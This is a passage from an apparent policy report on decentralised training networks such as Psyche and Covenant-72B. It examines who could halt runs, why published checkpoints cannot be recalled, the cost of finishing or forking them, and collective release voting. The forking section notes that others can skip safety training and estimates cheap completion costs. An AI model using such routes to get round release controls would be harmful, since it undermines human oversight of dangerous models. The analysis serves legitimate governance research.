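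In an average round, seven or eight contributors submitted updates that never reached the model because they failed a check, looked poor or copied, or fell outside the top 20. These rejections affected the training, but the rejected contributors did not lose access to the model.

The validator could also have halted the run, either by selecting no updates, which would have left the model unchanged, or by going offline, which would have left contributors not knowing which updates to apply. They could then have continued only by agreeing on another way to choose. So a run that anyone could join still depended on a central selection step. Gauntlet's tests measure prediction and check for cheating, so an update that made the model better at something dangerous could pass all of them.

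Lidin and colleagues don't name the operator of this validator. Covenant AI, which organised the run, is the most likely candidate. An earlier paper that introduced Gauntlet lists both Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, and Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, as authors. Within about a year of that paper's publication in 2025, the two men were publicly accusing each other.

### Data, storage and the upload account

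Whoever supplies the training data can also interrupt a run. Psyche lets each client keep its own copy of the data or fetch it from a server. If every client relies on a single server, its operator can stop them all by shutting it down. Local copies remove that control. The Covenant-72B team prepared the text in advance and hosted it online in pieces, which contributors downloaded before they needed them. If the team had taken the pieces down, training would have continued until contributors used up what they had. Much of the text came from DCLM, a public collection, so a determined group could have prepared it again.

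Whoever runs the connections between machines has less control in Psyche than in Covenant-72B. Nous expects around 90% of connections between Psyche clients to be direct, with relay servers handling the rest, so a relay operator could cause little more than inconvenience. In Covenant-72B, every update went through storage folders at one company, Cloudflare. Contributors therefore did not have to connect to each other, but Cloudflare could have interrupted the exchange by closing the accounts. The contributors could then have moved to another storage provider if somebody had changed the software and the others had adopted the change.

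The checkpoints appear on the Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face account, whose team includes Bowen Peng, the chief scientist of Nous, and Jeffrey Quesnelle, its chief technology officer. In November 2025, the three latest updates in the account's activity feed were all under one user's name. Somebody may have uploaded them by hand, or contributors' clients may have used that user's access. A few people connected with Nous control the account and could presumably close it to new uploads. Hugging Face could do the same.

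Closing the account would not necessarily stop the training, because clients can get the weights directly from each other. It also would not recall copies of checkpoints that had already been downloaded. The largest Consilience repository showed about 170,000 downloads, though some of these may have come from the network's own machines.

### Payments and the power to leave

Contributors can always switch off their own computers. Nous advertises that a data centre can leave Psyche when it finds a more profitable use for its chips. One departure makes little difference, but Psyche pauses when the number of clients falls below a minimum. With n clients and a minimum of m, the run pauses once n − m + 1 clients leave. Hermes 4.3 used 24 nodes, so if the minimum were 16, nine departures would pause the run, and a single firm might own nine nodes. The pause lasts only until replacements arrive,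 so the same firm would have less power in a network that really was open to everyone.

A run that falls below its minimum number of contributors uploads a checkpoint before it pauses. If enough contributors left because they considered the model dangerous, the run would therefore publish the model's latest version.

Covenant-72B had no reported minimum of this kind, and departures mainly slowed it down. Each contributor trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round (192 passages of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps). Without interruptions, the run of 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days, with the average of 16.9 accepted contributors, and 137 days with ten. The team set the rewards so that new contributors would join quickly when others left.

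Whoever controls the rewards can therefore influence a run without changing the model directly. Contributors with eight B200 chips could earn money from them elsewhere, and many would probably leave if the payments stopped. This kind of influence is harder to assess for Psyche. OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution* describes token rewards for training and checking, with deductions for faulty work. However, it bases this description on a social media post and notes that nobody had officially announced a token.

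### How Consilience ended

Consilience did not end because its contributors left. Nous decided to do something else.

The date is uncertain because the announcement is undated. The last update to a Consilience repository was on 14 August 2025, which suggests that training stopped then or soon afterwards, because another epoch should have produced another upload. By late October the same account had a starting model for the smaller experiments that came next, so Nous must have changed course between those dates. Lidin and colleagues still called Consilience "ongoing" in their 2026 report, apparently because they either hadn't seen the announcement or considered later Psyche runs part of the same effort.

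They report 1.2 trillion tokens for the checkpoint they tested. This is probably the final total, because the checkpoint comes from the repository last updated on 14 August. It also fits Nous's claim that Consilience was the largest run of its kind by both number of weights and amount of data, since INTELLECT-1 used one trillion tokens.

Nous said that the run had proved its point and that it now wanted better models. Besides the smaller runs on different mixtures of training data, it planned to use Psyche to further train a 36-billion-weight model from ByteDance. Nous might well have had disappointing results in mind too, though it doesn't mention them. In the comparison by Lidin and colleagues, Consilience answered 24.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

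Nous also doesn't mention asking the contributors about the decision. It may have talked to them privately, which would have been easy with a short list of approved providers. On its public forum, a thread from 9 October 2025 called "Psyche - Future Directions" received no replies. Nous announced the decision as its own, with most of the planned training still to come, and the contract on Solana didn't prevent it.

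The contributors to Hermes 4.3, the next large project, had even less leverage. Nous trained the model twice, once on Psyche and once in the ordinary way, to compare the results, so it would still have had a finished model if all 24 Psyche nodes had left. Nous released both versions and said the Psyche one did better.

Other operators also stop projects when their plans change. The documentation of Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised AI, includes an archive of "paused testnet products". It is normal for experiments to end, but anyone relying on a network to keep running without its founders has reason to check what happens when they lose interest.

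### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The conflict over Bittensor in April 2026 was about who controls a network that several projects share. Bittensor consists of many *subnets*, which are separate projects on one blockchain. The network has a token called TAO, and each subnet has its own token, called alpha. Bittensor regularly creates new tokens and distributes them to the subnets and the people who work on them, in payments called *emissions*. Covenant AI had three subnets, including Subnet 3, which ran Covenant-72B.

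On 9 April, Dare announced on X that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) quotes his statement at length. He wrote that Bittensor had attracted people by promising that no single entity controlled it, and he called that promise "a lie". Three people jointly hold the keys for changing the network's software. Dare claimed that Steeves in effect controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked, "without process and without consensus".

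Dare accused Steeves of taking four measures against Covenant AI:

- suspending emissions to its subnets
- removing its power to moderate its own community channels
- deprecating its subnet infrastructure (declaring it obsolete) without agreement
- selling large, visible amounts of tokens at times of conflict, to put the company under economic pressure

He regarded these as punishment by a man who wanted to regain control of a project that had grown too big for him.

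TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. Several users on X criticised Covenant AI for leaving without warning its community, and one called its conduct egotistical and dishonourable.

Steeves's first posts did not answer the charges. He predicted that the affair would produce the first subnets to run "headless", apparently meaning without an owner in charge. He also announced that Bittensor would introduce "lock-based subnet ownership", which would make control of a subnet depend on a team's long-term commitment of tokens. Investors could see well in advance if an owner was preparing to sell, and could shift their support to another team, or an AI agent, to manage the subnet.

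The next day he replied point by point, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote. He said he had sold some of his alpha in Covenant AI's three subnets because they weren't running and were set to burn (destroy) nearly all of their rewards instead of paying them out. He added that the sales had affected emissions the way any purchase or sale on Bittensor does, and that he had no privileges beyond those of other TAO holders.

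On moderation, Steeves said Dare had shut down his own channels. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, because Dare was removing "genuine, honest criticism", but said he had later restored that ability and had never taken away Dare's role as moderator. He said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He called the token sales "not large", said they came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and added that someone in his position couldn't sell without people noticing.

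The two accounts of the emissions are closer than they look. Steeves denies having a switch for emissions, but he accepts that he sold tokens and that sales change emissions. An investor with large holdings can therefore reduce a subnet's income without any special authority. If his figure of 1% is right, Steeves's sales may have reduced the subnet's income very little.

Steeves's denial also leaves out the most important point, whether he effectively controlled the three-person group. The Block reported that he did not respond to that claim. Anyone who controls the group may be able to change the network's rules, possibly including those for emissions. If Steeves had that control, "I do not have the ability" would be true of his ordinary account but misleading about his power. His silence doesn't prove Dare right, and Dare, who had just left with his company's reputation at stake, had his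 own reasons to blame Steeves. The reports include no independent examination of who uses the keys.

The episode is limited evidence about the release of models, because both men were arguing about payments, chat channels and software for a token network. Dare didn't accuse Steeves of altering Covenant-72B, blocking access to it or stopping its training, which had already finished. Covenant AI could still train models, and Dare said that its work would continue elsewhere. The company's departure didn't affect the published weights.

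It does show how somebody could put pressure on a run in progress. A cut in emissions would have reduced the income of Covenant-72B's contributors, and some might have left for that reason alone. The organisers would then have had to find money elsewhere, move to another network or accept slower training. Steeves's plan for subnet ownership could also let investors replace the team that manages a subnet. If that happened during a run, the new managers might be able to change its settings or end it, but they would have no more control over existing copies of the weights than the old managers had.

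### Who could have halted these runs

The table gives a judgement for each of the main runs. For the two by Prime Intellect it relies on the designs described earlier.

| Run | Who could halt training in practice | How | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | Turning the network to other models | Nous did so in 2025 |
| | Enough contributors together | Leaving until the run fell below its minimum | Follows from the design |
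| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Pausing the shared training | It paused the run whenever new nodes joined |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | Switching off the trusted machines that updated the weights | Follows from the design |
| Covenant-72B | The operator of the validator, probably Covenant AI | Selecting no more updates | Follows from the design; operator unconfirmed |
| | Whoever controls Bittensor's upgrades, indirectly | Changing or ending the payments | Disputed, and no sign that it happened during the run |

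Each of these runs had at least one organisation that could probably have stopped the training, usually the one that started it. The claim that nobody controls them is mostly wrong for now. It could become more accurate if a network gave up its upgrade keys, let many independent validators choose the updates and stopped relying on one team for data and software. Even then, the contributors could agree to stop.

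But halting a run would not have taken back any copies of the weights that other people already had.

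## What stopping a run does to checkpoints already published

Nous Research stopped training Consilience in 2025 but did not withdraw the model. In mid-November, three months after the last update, the Psyche Foundation still offered the checkpoints publicly on Hugging Face. Former contributors and people who had already downloaded them may also have kept copies.

After the run ended, newcomers could no longer get checkpoints directly from Psyche's clients. They needed the public file on Hugging Face or a copy someone had saved, so Hugging Face matters more after a run than during it.

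### Starting again from a checkpoint

Other people can start a *fork*, which is a new run or model that begins from a published checkpoint. They need the weights, a training program, text to train on and enough computers. For Consilience, only the computers would cost much, because Nous published Psyche's code and used public collections of text. A fork may lack the optimizer state, but its organisers can build up new running averages by taking very small steps at first.

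People who continue training from a published checkpoint don't have to follow the original plan. They can choose different text, train the model for one narrow purpose, or skip any safety training the first team intended. Nous Research's plan to train its assistant Hermes 4 from ByteDance's model was a fork of this kind. Once ByteDance had published the weights, it could not have stopped Nous by changing or ending its own training.

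### Estimating the quality of an unfinished model

How much a stop prevents depends on how good the model already is. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted a formula to the final results:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the *loss*, or prediction error, measured as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E = 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms, with A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, are the error added by the model's limited size and the limited amount of training text.

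These constants are somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the second problem. The corrected version is

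L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Consilience had 40 billion weights throughout, so only the last term could fall as training went on. The two versions give these losses at different points in the plan:

| Tokens | Share of the plan | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.1% | 2.327 | 2.272 |
| 200 billion | 1% | 2.072 | 2.069 |
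| 1.2 trillion (where Nous stopped) | 6% | 1.961 | 1.996 |
| 2 trillion | 10% | 1.939 | 1.982 |
| 10 trillion | 50% | 1.885 | 1.953 |
| 20 trillion | 100% | 1.868 | 1.945 |

With the original constants, stopping at 10% of the plan leaves the loss 0.070 higher than finishing would, which means the model gives the correct next token about 7% less probability on average. With the corrected constants, the gap is 0.038, or just under 4%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) has a third set of constants, for a different collection of web text, and they also produce a gap of 0.038, but that fit also used data from the 2022 experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

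By this measure, the last 90% of the computing would have improved the model very little. The corrected fit suggests that about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Consilience had reached 30 of a planned 500 when Nous stopped. Developers often train far beyond 20 because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one, but each additional trillion tokens helps less than the one before.

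### What the formula leaves out

The calculation applies the formula far outside the range of the 2022 experiments. The largest models in those experiments had a little over 16 billion weights, and none trained on more than 500 billion tokens, a fortieth of the Consilience plan. The formula also describes completed runs. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had the small weight updates that usually come at the end, so it would probably do somewhat worse than the table's estimate until somebody trained it through a short final stage of such updates.

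A bigger problem is that loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. With the original constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for the Consilience checkpoint and 1.95 for Covenant-72B. Yet in tests by Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of the MMLU knowledge questions correctly, while Consilience did no better than guessing. They also tested LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with less than a fifth of Consilience's weights. The formula predicts a worse loss for it, about 2.02, but it beat Consilience on all seven tests.

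The Consilience checkpoint apparently wasn't good, and there are several possible explanations. It hadn't had a final stage, its training text was different, and its training method may have worked less well than Nous hoped. Lidin and colleagues also had to test it with different software because its design was incompatible with the program they used for the other models, and they warn that their comparisons aren't fully controlled. Whatever the cause, the formula only estimates how much more text would help a run that is going well, and it can't show whether a given checkpoint is good.

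### The missing final stages

Many developers end pre-training with *annealing*, in which they shrink the corrections to the model's weights to almost nothing while training on carefully selected text. Covenant-72B's annealing used 14.2 billion tokens, about 1.3% of its total, in 90 rounds that would have taken about 32 hours at the usual pace. Around a quarter of the text was instructions with answers, another quarter was ordinary web text to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, and most of the rest was synthetic web pages, program code and mathematics.

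MMLU rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. The other six scores moved by less than a point, and four of them fell. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice at answering questions rather than new knowledge. But the organisers had already reduced the step size tenfold before annealing began, so a checkpoint from mid-run, when the steps are still large, could gain more.

Post-training can have a larger effect. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights that Arcee AI and Prime Intellect trained on 17 trillion tokens in a single cluster. The base model scored 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the post-trained version scored 63.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base model scored 66.0% and the post-trained version scored 75.3%. The team calls this post-training relatively light,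 because most of its time on the cluster had gone to pre-training. Part of the difference in scores may come from the tests, since the team used separate test suites for the two versions.

Arcee AI also published a Trinity Large checkpoint taken at 10 trillion tokens, before annealing, and offered it for research and fine-tuning. On the model page for a smaller model, *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, the company warns that the checkpoint isn't suitable for chatting or general use without further training. Arcee AI evidently considers unfinished models useful to people who know how to finish training them.

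Finishing a published checkpoint can be cheap. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Giving the Consilience checkpoint as much annealing and conversation training as Covenant-72B had, 29 billion tokens in all, would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that is about 4,800 chip-hours and costs just under $10,000. Nous Research says the model is small enough to train on a single server. A server with eight such chips would need about 25 days.

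Completing the original 20 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $6.3 million on the same assumptions. Few hobbyists have that much money, but people who forked the run to get a usable model could skip most of those tokens.

Reinforcement learning may be the exception. A long stage can require a lot of computing and thousands of tasks whose answers a program can check. Even the short stage for Trinity Large ran on a cluster of 2,048 chips. If a dangerous ability came mainly from a long, expensive stage, stopping before it would keep the ability from people who couldn't afford to reproduce that stage. Stopping would be much less effective against the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, who had a seven-figure budget.

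### Stopping in time

Suppose testers find a dangerous ability in the latest checkpoint of a data-parallel run, and the initiator stops training the same day. Stopping prevents later and perhaps worse versions, but the contributors already have the dangerous checkpoint. To keep the ability out of circulation, the initiator would have to stop based on a forecast, before any checkpoint had it. The forecast would also need to account for what others could add with little further training, so it would make sense to anneal and fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it.

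Consilience illustrates how early a run might have to be stopped. The dates on its 40-billion-weight repositories run from 30 April to 14 August 2025. If training proceeded evenly between those dates, the run passed 200 billion tokens after about 18 days. By the corrected formula, stopping then would have left the loss 0.12 above its planned final value, compared with 0.05 at the actual end. A stop in May would therefore have prevented more than twice as much of the planned improvement, but Nous would still have left a working language model in public.

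At the same pace, the rest of the plan would have taken another four and a half years. Nous might have found more contributors in that time, but most of the training it cancelled was still a long way off.

### Taking checkpoints down

After a run stops, the remaining way to limit access to its published checkpoints is through the website that hosts them. The owner of a Hugging Face repository can gate it. On the page for *Limbus*, a language model for psychology, visitors must log in, share their contact information and accept conditions before they can reach the files. A gate gives the owner a list of names and may deter casual users, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded, and anyone who gets access can upload the model elsewhere.

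An owner can also delete the repository. Runway did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, but other users put a mirror on the same site. A copy of Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Base* is also on Hugging Face under another account, so the company couldn't remove that copy by deleting its own files.

Hugging Face can act against an owner's wishes as well. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. But it can't stop people from sharing copies elsewhere. For example, someone leaked Meta's LLaMA as a torrent in March 2023, about a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests.

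Developers who ask others to delete copies of a model usually rely on copyright or a breach of the licence. Covenant AI gave up most of its basis for such requests when it published its intermediate checkpoints under an Apache licence, which lets people copy, change and redistribute them. The licensor can't revoke that permission from people who keep to the licence's terms. Prime Intellect used the same licence for INTELLECT-1. Either company could delete its own files and ask others to do the same, but people who complied with the licence could refuse.

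Removal might still work for files that hardly anyone wants. Prime Intellect's page for the step-39,200 checkpoint of INTELLECT-1 showed ten downloads in the previous month, and two of the lesser-known Consilience repositories showed four and five downloads. If Hugging Face removed such a file early, someone who didn't know a contributor might struggle to find it. Removal is much less likely to work for the main Consilience checkpoint, which has been downloaded 170,000 times.

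Prime Intellect names Hugging Face among the contributors to INTELLECT-1, so the company that would have to decide whether to take the model down had helped to train it.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, for $12.9 billion. The deal had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that it still needed regulators' approval. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI, according to two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

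The department's question and Nvidia's promises are both about competition. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Hugging Face will support open models "from every model builder" and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use the platform. These promises could make Nvidia reluctant to remove a controversial model, but they don't settle what it would do about a dangerous one.

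Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep open models available, because people who download them need chips to run them. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Huang shared a letter in which 25 companies, including Hugging Face, urged the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models. An owner with this interest would probably pose little risk to a network that publishes its checkpoints.

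Government pressure could have the opposite effect. Nvidia needs American export licences to sell some of its advanced chips abroad, so officials might have more influence over Hugging Face if Nvidia owned it. There is no sign so far that anyone has tried to use the deal this way.

Huang's promises also depend partly on him staying at Nvidia. He left on 12 November, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that his company would keep fighting for open-source AI. Nvidia's board then reinstated Huang, who returned to work on 1 December. Until the sale closes, Hugging Face decides for itself which models to take down.

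## Letting the contributors decide together

The contributors to Psyche and Covenant-72B supplied the computers and had the weights, but Nous Research and Covenant AI decided how to publish them. A network could instead let its contributors decide together. It would then need a way to count their votes, and the losing side would need a reason to accept the result.

### Six ways to hold the decision

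The simplest arrangement leaves the release decision with the initiator. Its only technical requirement is control of the account where the official files appear.

Giving each contributor one vote works only if each vote comes from a different person. A blockchain doesn't ensure this, because one firm can register many identities (a *Sybil attack*). Identity checks would help, but they would bring back some of the vetting that permissionless networks avoid. The voting rules must also define who counts as a contributor. If only the 20 or so current contributors to Covenant-72B could have voted, 11 of them could have decided for some 50 former contributors who still had older copies of the model.

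Voting by computing power avoids the identity problem, since a data centre gains no chips by splitting itself into ten accounts. This kind of voting needs a reliable record of accepted work. Large data centres would dominate. In a run with 24 equal nodes, a firm running 13 of them would have a majority. The validator's operator would also have influence, because rejecting a contributor's updates would reduce that contributor's votes.

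Token voting needs only a smart contract that counts each holder's tokens at a set time. But anyone can buy tokens, so the voters may include investors who never trained the model and exclude contributors who sold their rewards. Founders and early investors would probably dominate the vote.

Several parties could also each hold a share of the key to an encrypted copy of the model, so that a set number of them must agree before anyone can open it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. If any two holders are to be enough, whoever divides the key chooses a straight line whose height at x = 0 is the key and gives each holder a different point on it. With the key 7 and the line y = 7 + 3x, the points might be (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point fits every possible key. Requiring k holders takes a curve of degree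 k − 1.

If releasing the model requires k of n shares, any n − k + 1 holders can block it. Whoever chooses the holders therefore has most of the power. The group is also only as independent as its members, as the dispute over Bittensor's three keyholders showed.

Finally, the initiator can set a release rule before the run and require everyone who joins to accept it. Psyche's upload after every epoch is one such rule, though it never leads to a model being withheld. A stricter rule might allow publication only if the model scores below a limit on a test of dangerous knowledge. A smart contract can't practically run that test on a model with 40 billion weights, so somebody has to run it and report the score. The people who write the rule, run the test or can change the contract would have the most influence over the decision. Setting the rule early makes it harder to adjust to suit a particular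 release, but the people writing it have to guess what the model will be able to do.

### A vote among people who already have the weights

None of these schemes removes the copies that contributors have. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that nobody leaks is about 82% with 20 holders and 49% with 70. For 70 holders to have a 95% chance of keeping the model private, each holder's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.07%, or one in 1,400.

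A majority vote to withhold a model binds only those who comply, so whether the model stays private depends much more on how the losing side behaves than on the margin of the vote. Suppose that 70 holders vote 60 to 10 against publishing, and that each member of the majority leaks with probability 0.1% and each member of the minority with probability 20%. The chance that the model stays private is then 10%. If the ten accept their defeat and each one's probability of leaking falls to 1%, the chance rises to 85%.

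A shared key doesn't solve this, because contributors need unencrypted weights for data-parallel training. The key could protect only a version they never had, such as the chat model Covenant AI made after the run, and whoever encrypted that version would have to delete the unencrypted copy.

Voting also takes time. If Psyche uploaded a checkpoint every 8.3 hours, eight more would go online during a three-day vote on whether to publish, unless the network suspended uploads first.

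### The most optimistic holder

People with good intentions can leak a model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. A harmful action can then happen because just one member overestimates its value. The most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, a problem the paper calls the *unilateralist's curse*.

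Applied to weights, their model works as follows. Publishing has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of n holders estimates V with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, a single holder wrongly publishes with probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

and at least one of n holders does so with probability

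1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − F(−V)ⁿ

For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

| True value of publishing | 1 holder | 4 holders | 20 holders | 70 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 37% | 80% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 9% |

A majority vote would work much better than letting each holder decide alone, if everyone obeyed it. At V = −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five holders publishes, but only a 3% chance that a majority favours publishing. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest, among other norms, that people in this position promote a majority vote and accept its result. Where a vote isn't possible, each person could imagine one and follow the likely outcome.

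They also describe a kind of participant who would cause trouble in a training network. In their example, four of five nations agree to obey a vote on a geoengineering project, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It may be fair to exclude the fifth nation from the vote. But a contributor with the same attitude would still have the weights after being excluded.

The model assumes that people's errors are independent and don't lean in one direction. Contributors who read the same test results will probably make similar mistakes, so 70 of them may behave like a much smaller number of independent judges, and the table overstates the danger. But people who join a network that advertises open models probably lean towards publishing, and a vote evens out random errors but not a shared bias like this one.

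The same mathematics applies when any one member can block an action. If a shared key required every holder's agreement, the most pessimistic holder would decide, and the group would withhold some models it ought to release.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse is mostly beneficial, and cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that deferring to the group might not have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. A contributor could likewise be right to leak a useful model that a majority was hiding for profit. But a contributor who is unsure has good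 reason to wait, because the group can still release the model later, while a leak can't be undone.

### How BigScience agreed on terms for BLOOM

A large collaboration has agreed on release terms before. In 2021 and 2022, the BigScience workshop built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) names Hugging Face as the workshop's coordinator. More than 1,200 people registered, and the organisers could identify 365 of them as direct contributors to the published results.

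*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the BigScience project made decisions. The participants formed 30 working groups with their own chairs. They aimed for consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise before going ahead. They drafted an ethical charter through meetings and written comments, then adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for the discussions.

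*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the public release of a language model as the goal of the collaboration, so people knew when they joined that the model was meant to be released. The group still had to decide the terms. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), it first considered banning commercial use. It dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define, and whether a use was commercial often had less to do with the risk of harm than its other features.

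Instead, the group wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which gives everyone access to the model but forbids certain uses. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, project member yjernite attributes the license to "several conversations between many of the BigScience participants" and doesn't mention a formal vote. One researcher objected to a clause that forbids spreading generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. He works on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship but fails if the text is labeled as machine-written.

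The licence is dated 19 May 2022. In late June, Jernite and colleagues wrote of making the weights available "once training is over", and BLOOM came out in early July. The group therefore settled its terms while it still controlled the weights.

It could do so because BLOOM was trained on a single machine, the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, which the project used through a government grant. Volunteers contributed text, code, tests and legal advice, and most of this work did not require a copy of the weights. Some engineers must have had access to them, but a linguist who disliked the licence probably couldn't have published the model in protest, whereas a contributor to Covenant-72B could have.

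It also helped that the project didn't pay its volunteers, so a stricter licence didn't cost them any income. Hugging Face helped too, by providing one full-time and one part-time manager and often putting in resources when consensus was too slow for a deadline. Akiki and colleagues think it far from certain that the project would have achieved what it did without this support. They helped to run the project, and several of them were at Hugging Face. Only 24 participants answered the closing survey, and many of those wanted more steering.

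Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stronger Together* that an ethical charter can't easily be enforced on its own, so BigScience put its values into a licence. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include at least the same restrictions. But BigScience never became a legal entity, and BigScience (2022) names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, so it is unclear who would go to court to enforce the licence. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) raises a similar problem with the successor licence. If someone uses a company's modified version of a BigScience model to harass a person, it is uncertain whether the victim, the company or BigScience could sue.

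The follow-up project, BigCode, also put its procedures in writing. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) covers internal decisions and model release, and is meant as an example for later projects.

### Collective authority in the training networks

It is unclear whether any decentralised training network has a comparable agreement. Neither Nous Research nor Covenant AI mentions a vote among contributors. An initiator and a few data centres could have signed a private contract about the weights. Unlike BLOOM's licence, the public licences of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B don't restrict particular uses.

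Two companies have proposed shared ownership. Prime Intellect planned a "decentralized protocol for collective ownership of AI models", but didn't explain who would decide whether to release a model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes Pluralis's approach, in which contributors receive ownership in proportion to the computing they supply. Long accepts that larger contributors would have more influence, and wants changes to the model to require the agreement of many participants, but doesn't give a voting rule. The proposal also depends on nobody being able to extract the full weights, a condition that data-parallel runs don't meet.

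The main argument for collective authority is legitimacy. Long argues that people in smaller countries could help decide how models are designed instead of only using what companies elsewhere have built. However, contributors are only a small part of the public. Contributing to Covenant-72B, for example, required eight B200 chips, which few people can afford. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, while nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it. A vote among the three would be hard to defend. A network could let outsiders vote, but contributors would then have to obey people who don't have the weights.

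A vote that contributors considered fair could still help keep a model private, even without any means of enforcement. For example, if it lowered each contributor's chance of leaking from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that 70 holders keep the model private would rise from 49% to 93%. The two leak rates are only assumptions.

Shared authority also prevents any single owner from selling the model, giving in to pressure or suddenly changing course. But someone still has to write the ballot question, count the votes and upload the files. BigScience emphasized consensus but still relied heavily on one company.

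Payments are a more serious difficulty, because contributors who earn more when a model is released would be voting on their own income. Long sees a related problem with stopping a valuable model, because participants would have to give up expected profits. A network could reduce the conflict by paying for accepted work whether or not it releases the model, but token holders would still benefit if a well-known release raised the token's price. In a network that sells access to its models, members might instead vote to withhold a harmless model to protect their revenue.

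If a few investors held most of the tokens, they would control the release decision. The network could cap each holder's votes, but large holders could split their tokens across many accounts, so the cap would work only with identity checks.

Low turnout concentrates voting power further. If the owners of 10% of the tokens vote, just over 5% of all tokens is enough to win. BigScience's survey got 24 replies, which suggests that even volunteers who believe in a project may not respond, although a release vote would presumably interest them more. A network could keep the model private unless enough people vote, but opponents of a release could then block it by not voting. Any contributor with the weights could also still publish them without waiting for the result.

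## Networks in which no participant holds the whole model

A contributor to a data-parallel run can leak the model because the training method requires each contributor to hold a full copy. If each held only a piece, keeping the model private would no longer depend on everyone who lost the vote choosing not to leak it. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, proposed such networks in December 2024 and called the idea *Protocol Learning*.

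### Long's proposal

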